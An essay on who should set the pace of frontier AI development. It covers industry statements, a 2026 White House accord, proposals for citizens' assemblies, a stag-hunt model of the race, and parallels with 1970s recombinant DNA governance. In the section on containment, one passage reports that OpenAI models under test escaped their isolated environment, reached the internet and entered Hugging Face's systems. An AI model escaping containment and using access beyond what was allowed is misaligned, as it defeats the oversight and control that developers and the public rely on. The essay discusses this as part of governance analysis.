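In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, company executives and some scholars from other fields to Asilomar, where they agreed on 23 principles. The organisers chose the site because of the 1975 conference, according to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*. They kept a principle only if at least 90 per cent of attendees supported it. Under one principle, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Under another, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, should be developed only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals". The attendees couldn't know which ideals were widely shared because the public wasn't there, and they didn't propose a way to find out.

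The 23 Asilomar AI Principles contained nothing as definite as the biologists' 1975 guidelines, which matched each class of experiment to a type of laboratory. In March 2023 more than 10,000 people signed a letter that cited the principles and asked companies to pause training their most powerful systems, but no major company did.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among them. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge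 international coordination to pace automated research*).

Some critics suspected the signatories of wanting rules that would protect their employers from competition. O'Callahan (2026) replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He may well be right, but Paul Berg and his colleagues were also sincere without being representative, and the signatories all worked for companies that build the technology. The AI researcher Virginia Dignum called her response "Pacing is not direction", which is a good distinction because the tools the employees wanted could slow everybody down without anyone having asked the public what AI is for.

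On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed independent evaluators with employee-level access inside AI companies, shared safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China where possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. The leaders of these competing companies held the exchange openly, but the public had no part in it. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) points out that, under Amodei's proposal, companies in democracies could slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. The acceptable pace would then depend on how far behind a rival was rather than on how much risk the people exposed to it had accepted.

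President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. He also threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development, according to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026). On 29 September the companies' leaders joined him at the White House to sign an Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. The accord endorses regular meetings between the companies to set safety standards. The companies had feared that such meetings might break antitrust law. The next morning the head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had attended the signing, revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories.

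Austin suspects that the administration is saving antitrust enforcement to use against any slowdown it dislikes. That is a guess about motives, but the accord does let officials decide which kinds of cooperation to tolerate. Congress didn't vote on the accord, and the public had no formal role in it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The companies first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They are modelling the authority on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' body works only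 because a federal agency supervises it, and the AI companies' version would have no such supervisor.

In November 2026 six governments and ten AI companies signed the "Paris call", in which the companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises. The scientists at Asilomar in 1975 had also chosen who could attend, but NIH was ready to turn their statement into rules.

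### A petition, a council and a world assembly

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, who were self-selected and had no power except publicity.

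The statement would require the public's agreement even for a superintelligence that scientists considered safe, a condition that the companies' plans leave out. Its greatest weakness is that it doesn't specify who would measure public support, in which countries, or how much would be enough. The organisers of the 2015 summit on human gene editing also left this unspecified when they required societal consensus, and later committees dropped the condition. Governments could hold referendums, but a country that voted against superintelligence would still have to live with one built in a country that approved it.

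In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a narrower plan with a means of enforcement. A council of 100 Americans, chosen by lot to represent the country, would serve for two years. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three model constitutions like the one Anthropic wrote for Claude. AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would check the submissions for gaps and undue risks. Companies could ignore the council only if they gave up federal contracts that required one of its constitutions.

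This would give the public some control over models that companies now shape alone. NIH applied similar pressure by making its guidelines a condition of research funding, which worked on universities but not on companies that didn't want the money. Frazier expects few AI companies to turn down federal business.

The weakest step is the preparation before the council votes. Experts from government and industry would write the briefing, and a company with hundreds of researchers could draft a much more polished constitution than volunteers who had spent their time collecting signatures. The council would also have no say over the pace, because a constitution covers how a model behaves, not when its developer starts training the next one.

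In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose letting the public influence the pace of development through a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. They intend it to overcome mistrust between rivals who would each slow down if they believed the others would.

The idea of a world assembly on AI isn't new. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already argued for choosing people by lot. Landemore gave a fuller timetable in August 2026, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*:

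- Companies whose chatbots reach about a billion people would ask users what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months.
- People from many countries would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI models as facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would report to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

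The resulting global constitution for AI would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face consequences for ignoring. For AI, those consequences might include exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable deals on chips. Relying on such penalties is the weakest step in her plan, because only governments and companies could impose them, and the constitution is supposed to restrain both.

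### Rousseau's hunters

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the familiar description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting no matter what the others do. Landemore and Tang think the race is more like a stag hunt, a parable of Rousseau's in which a party of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare to the stag, so hunters leave only because they fear that someone else will. In AI, the stag is development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a company or country gets by racing on.

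The table gives invented payoffs for one company in each game.

| The company's choice | All the others pace themselves | At least one other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace itself, in either game | 10 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 4 | 4 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has the higher payoff in both columns, so a company has no reason to slow down even if it trusts the others. In the stag hunt, the better choice depends on *p*, the probability that all the others will pace themselves. Pacing has an average payoff of 10*p* and racing has a payoff of 4, so a company should pace itself if *p* is above 0.4.

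Suppose the company has five rivals, and each is independently 90 per cent likely to keep its word. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which is enough for the company to pace itself. With nine rivals the chance drops to 39 per cent, so the company should race, even though each rival is as reliable as before. If better monitoring raised confidence in each of the nine to 95 per cent, the chance would be 63 per cent and the company should pace itself.

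Landemore and Tang argue that this kind of assurance requires both verification and a witness whom every side believes. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could do the verifying. But the companies would hire these evaluators and define the risk limits, so competitors would have little reason to be reassured, and rival governments even less. An assembly that belonged to no company or state might be a more credible witness.

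This works only if the players prefer a shared slowdown to the lead, as in a stag hunt. Someone who thinks the danger is small will prefer the lead, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump called the warnings exaggerated, and Austin quotes a Federal Trade Commission official who said that America "absolutely" needed to win the race. An assembly could reassure a government that fears cheating, but a government that wants to win would have to be convinced that the danger is real, and scientists are better placed to do that than people chosen by lot.

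It's also not obvious that the witness has to be a group of ordinary citizens. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, and each trusted its own inspectors. Verifying what happens in a data centre is a technical job, so an assembly would have to rely on experts. Ordinary people could contribute more by helping to set the limits, because an inspector can report what a model can do but not whether the people exposed to the risk should accept it.

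### What a nine-month process costs

The research group METR measures AI models by the length of task they can complete 50 per cent of the time, with length defined as the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

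If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/4) in *m* months. Over a nine-month process, that is 2^2.25, or about 4.8. If models could handle 16-hour tasks (two working days) when the organisers sent out invitations, their successors could handle 76-hour tasks (nearly two working weeks) by the time the members reported.

| Process | Months | Growth in task length |
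|---|---|---|
| The briefing for Frazier's council | 3 | 1.7 times |
| An assembly, from invitations to report | 9 | 4.8 times |
| A slower assembly | 12 | 8 times |
| One term of Frazier's council | 24 | 64 times |

These figures shouldn't carry too much weight. The trend may not continue, METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a model that can do a task five times as long isn't necessarily five times as dangerous. But the objection would be serious even if progress were half as fast, because people who spent the spring learning what AI models can do would make their recommendations in the winter about models that had since been replaced.

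Elected legislatures are also slow, often slower than public consultation. In mid-October 2026 Congress still hadn't passed a federal AI law. Governments can act quickly when officials already have the power, as in June, when the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The need for speed is therefore a reason to decide in advance who may stop a model and on what grounds, and the public can help make that decision.

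How much the delay matters depends on the question. An assembly's answers would go out of date quickly if it had to decide:

- whether a particular model is safe to release
- which tests would reveal a dangerous ability
- how much computing power should trigger an inspection

Its answers would last longer on other questions:

- how much risk of death or injury people would accept in return for faster medical research
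- who should have the authority to order a halt, and who should be able to overrule them
- what evidence a company should need before it may resume
- who should pay when a model harms people who never used it

A draft law from Anthropic raises both a technical question and a question about values. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could have a model blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Testers can assess whether a model poses such a risk, and their answer will change with every release. Setting the limit at 50 people, rather than 5 or 500, is a decision about values. An assembly could have debated that limit at any time in the past three years, and nine months of technical progress won't make its answer obsolete.

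People's answers to some questions about values change as they see more of the technology. They might accept more risk after AI had found a treatment for a common cancer, or less after a serious accident. A standing panel, whose members stay in post, can meet again at short notice without months of recruitment and briefing. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* recommends such panels, together with parallel juries on separate topics, but probably overstates the panels' ability to match the pace of technical change. Panel members would also gradually become less like the public they were drawn from, and lobbyists could target them more easily.

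### Experts, secrets and interested parties

The objection from expertise has much the same answer. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies should not diagnose technical incidents, which takes specialists and has to happen fast. They would instead say beforehand how much risk society will bear, help set limits on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether officials kept to them. The lay board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could follow a dispute between biologists, but it didn't have to work out quickly what had gone wrong inside a laboratory.

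Experts and executives already make judgments about values. Austin quotes Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI and the freedom it gives people. His knowledge of AI doesn't give his view on that trade-off any special authority, though plenty of people might agree with him. Two biologists had the same argument in 1973, over whether cancer research could justify five or ten deaths.

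The public might also decide to leave a lot to experts. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set guardrails for AI. If an assembly chose to defer to experts after hearing the alternatives, the experts would have a mandate they now lack.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. The evidence about a dangerous model may include instructions for an attack, or details that a competitor would like to copy. Courts show jurors confidential evidence behind closed doors, so ordinary people can keep secrets. But unlike a jury deciding one case, an assembly is supposed to persuade millions of people who weren't in the room, and it can't do that with reasons it isn't allowed to give. An assembly that sets general limits needs far fewer secrets than one that rules on a particular release, and evaluators could summarize the confidential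 evidence for it. The members would then depend on the evaluators' honesty, which is a good reason not to let companies choose the evaluators.

Interested parties can also influence an assembly indirectly. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* claims that choosing members by lot protects against capture. A lottery stops a company from picking the members, but the company may still supply the speakers, reading material or funding, much as EPFL supplied a speaker for the Swiss assembly it hosted.

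Landemore's plan is especially vulnerable to company influence at its first stage, because the companies would own the chatbots that ask the questions and summarise the replies. She acknowledges much of this, and cites a comparison in which The Economist found that 25 models often express more extreme values than the average respondent to the World Values Survey and understate the differences between people. She proposes using several models and having people check the draft in the later stages. But people who edit a draft tend to keep its structure, as the Cambridge board did when it reviewed NIH's guidelines. It would be safer for people to write the questions and to compare the models' summary with a random sample of replies.

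She also answers the complaint that chatbot users don't represent humanity. Early democratic constitutions excluded women, she says, and later generations corrected this. That isn't much comfort, since the correction often took more than a century. Her better answer is that the slower stages would bring in people the first stage missed.

### Competition between states, and whose public

Many people in Washington object to any slowdown because China would overtake the United States. Beijing has shown little interest in one either. Eunews reports that China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay with a warning about fearmongering and "vicious competition". Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hope that a global assembly could counter this rivalry by including voices from outside government. It could at least make it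 harder for each government to claim that its people demand a race. In the United States, polls already contradict that claim. Austin cites one in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, yet the administration's policy has not changed.

An assembly of 100 people that mirrored the world's population would have about 18 Indian members, 17 Chinese and 4 American. It's hard to imagine an American president treating that body as the neutral witness in a dispute with China. An American would also want to know whether the Chinese members could criticise their own government and go home safely. The organisers could instead give every region equal numbers, but then the assembly would no longer mirror humanity, and someone would have to define the regions.

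National bodies avoid this problem by leaving out most of the world's people. Frazier's 100 Americans would choose constitutions for models that people use all over the world. Amodei's plan relies on cooperation between democracies, and *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) examines the shortcomings of that approach. People in countries without a frontier AI company bear the risk of accidents but have no vote in the countries that could prevent those accidents. Landemore expects people in the West to emphasize privacy and precaution, and people in Africa and India to be more interested in economic development. She would publish the results by region so that a global average didn't hide such differences. Regional results would show governments where people disagree, but not whose view should decide the pace.

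### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the general call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) he makes five objections:

- Much of AI development doesn't call for democratic legitimation in the way that a state's power over its citizens does.
- Wider participation duplicates institutions that already govern companies and technologies.
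- It costs time and money, which creates injustices of its own.
- People who take part in particular decisions can overlook moral problems that lie outside them.
- Participation isn't the right remedy for the injustices that its supporters want to correct.

He would instead make the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic.

OpenAI's survey gives some support to the objection about oversights. Its participants judged one conversation at a time and favoured tailored political messages that could do harm on a huge scale. The point about cost is also fair, though organisers can reduce the injustice by choosing members by lot and paying them, as happened with the British jury on embryo editing.

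The objection about legitimation is much weaker for the pace of frontier AI than for a chatbot's conversational style. A company that imposes a risk of catastrophe on people who can't refuse it owes them a justification, even though it isn't issuing them commands. The claim that participation duplicates existing institutions holds only where such institutions exist. This makes it a good argument in the European Union, which has a general law on AI, but a poor one in the United States, where the most prominent agreement on frontier AI is voluntary.

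Even so, Himmelreich's alternative should come first in many cases. An agency that has legal powers, publishes its reasons and answers to elected politicians could protect people better than an assembly whose recommendations nobody has to follow. The assembly would be most useful for telling such an agency what limit on risk to enforce.

*AI and Democratic Publics* argues instead that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to deliberation among people chosen by lot, and recommends studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Citizens' assemblies usually disband once they have reported, so their members can't do much if a company breaks a promise two years later. Dockers on the American Pacific coast won job guarantees because their union lasted and could close the ports. The more than a thousand employees who signed a statement about pacing have some of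 the same power, since their companies can't easily train a model without them.

### How far the biological precedents carry over

Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) treats the citizens' board in Cambridge as a forgotten model for governing AI. The cases are similar in that both disputes were about letting a small group of specialists take a risk on behalf of their neighbours. But the technologies differ in ways that affect whether anyone could copy the process.

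Berg pointed out that most of the researchers who worked with recombinant DNA in the 1970s belonged to public institutions. They could speak freely, and because most of them needed federal grants, NIH could enforce its rules by threatening to withdraw the money. Most AI scientists work for companies, which keep their methods secret and lose revenue if they wait. Scientists in 1975 also acted partly out of self-interest, since many wrote rules in part to keep Congress from doing so. But a biologist who postponed an experiment risked losing a discovery to a rival, while an AI company that postpones a model may also lose customers and investors.

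Containment is also weaker for AI. The biologists could combine a sealed room with bacteria bred to die outside it. AI developers test models in isolated computing environments, but in July 2026 OpenAI models being tested broke out of theirs, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has a model that, like the weakened bacteria, is useful in the laboratory but harmless if it gets out. A company that publishes a model's weights also can't recall the copies.

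The number of actors is less discouraging, because training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies do it. With so few, they can watch one another, much as the few laboratories able to join DNA did in 1974. But this advantage may be temporary, because developers outside the leading group keep improving their models and, as in the stag hunt, each additional competitor makes restraint harder to sustain.

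Nobody outside the laboratory depended on recombinant DNA when Berg's committee asked for its moratorium in 1974. ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users by June 2026, according to Landemore. Slowing frontier development wouldn't take existing AI products away, because companies could keep selling the models they already have. But it would delay improvements that customers and shareholders expect, which would give many people reasons to oppose it that no one had in 1974.

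Finally, the kind of harm is different. The biologists mainly feared that an altered organism would escape and make people ill, and specialists in infection could test important parts of that fear, for instance by having volunteers swallow the laboratory strain. The worries about AI range from cyberattacks and biological weapons to a permanent loss of human control. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton attaches a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction to this last risk. Testers can't examine an unbuilt model, and testing its predecessor may not reveal what it will do.

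A pause in AI development may not produce reassuring evidence as quickly as the moratorium on recombinant DNA did. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A public body that recommended a pause would have to say what researchers should find out in the meantime and what result would allow work to resume. India's environment minister left that unclear when he stopped Bt brinjal in 2010.
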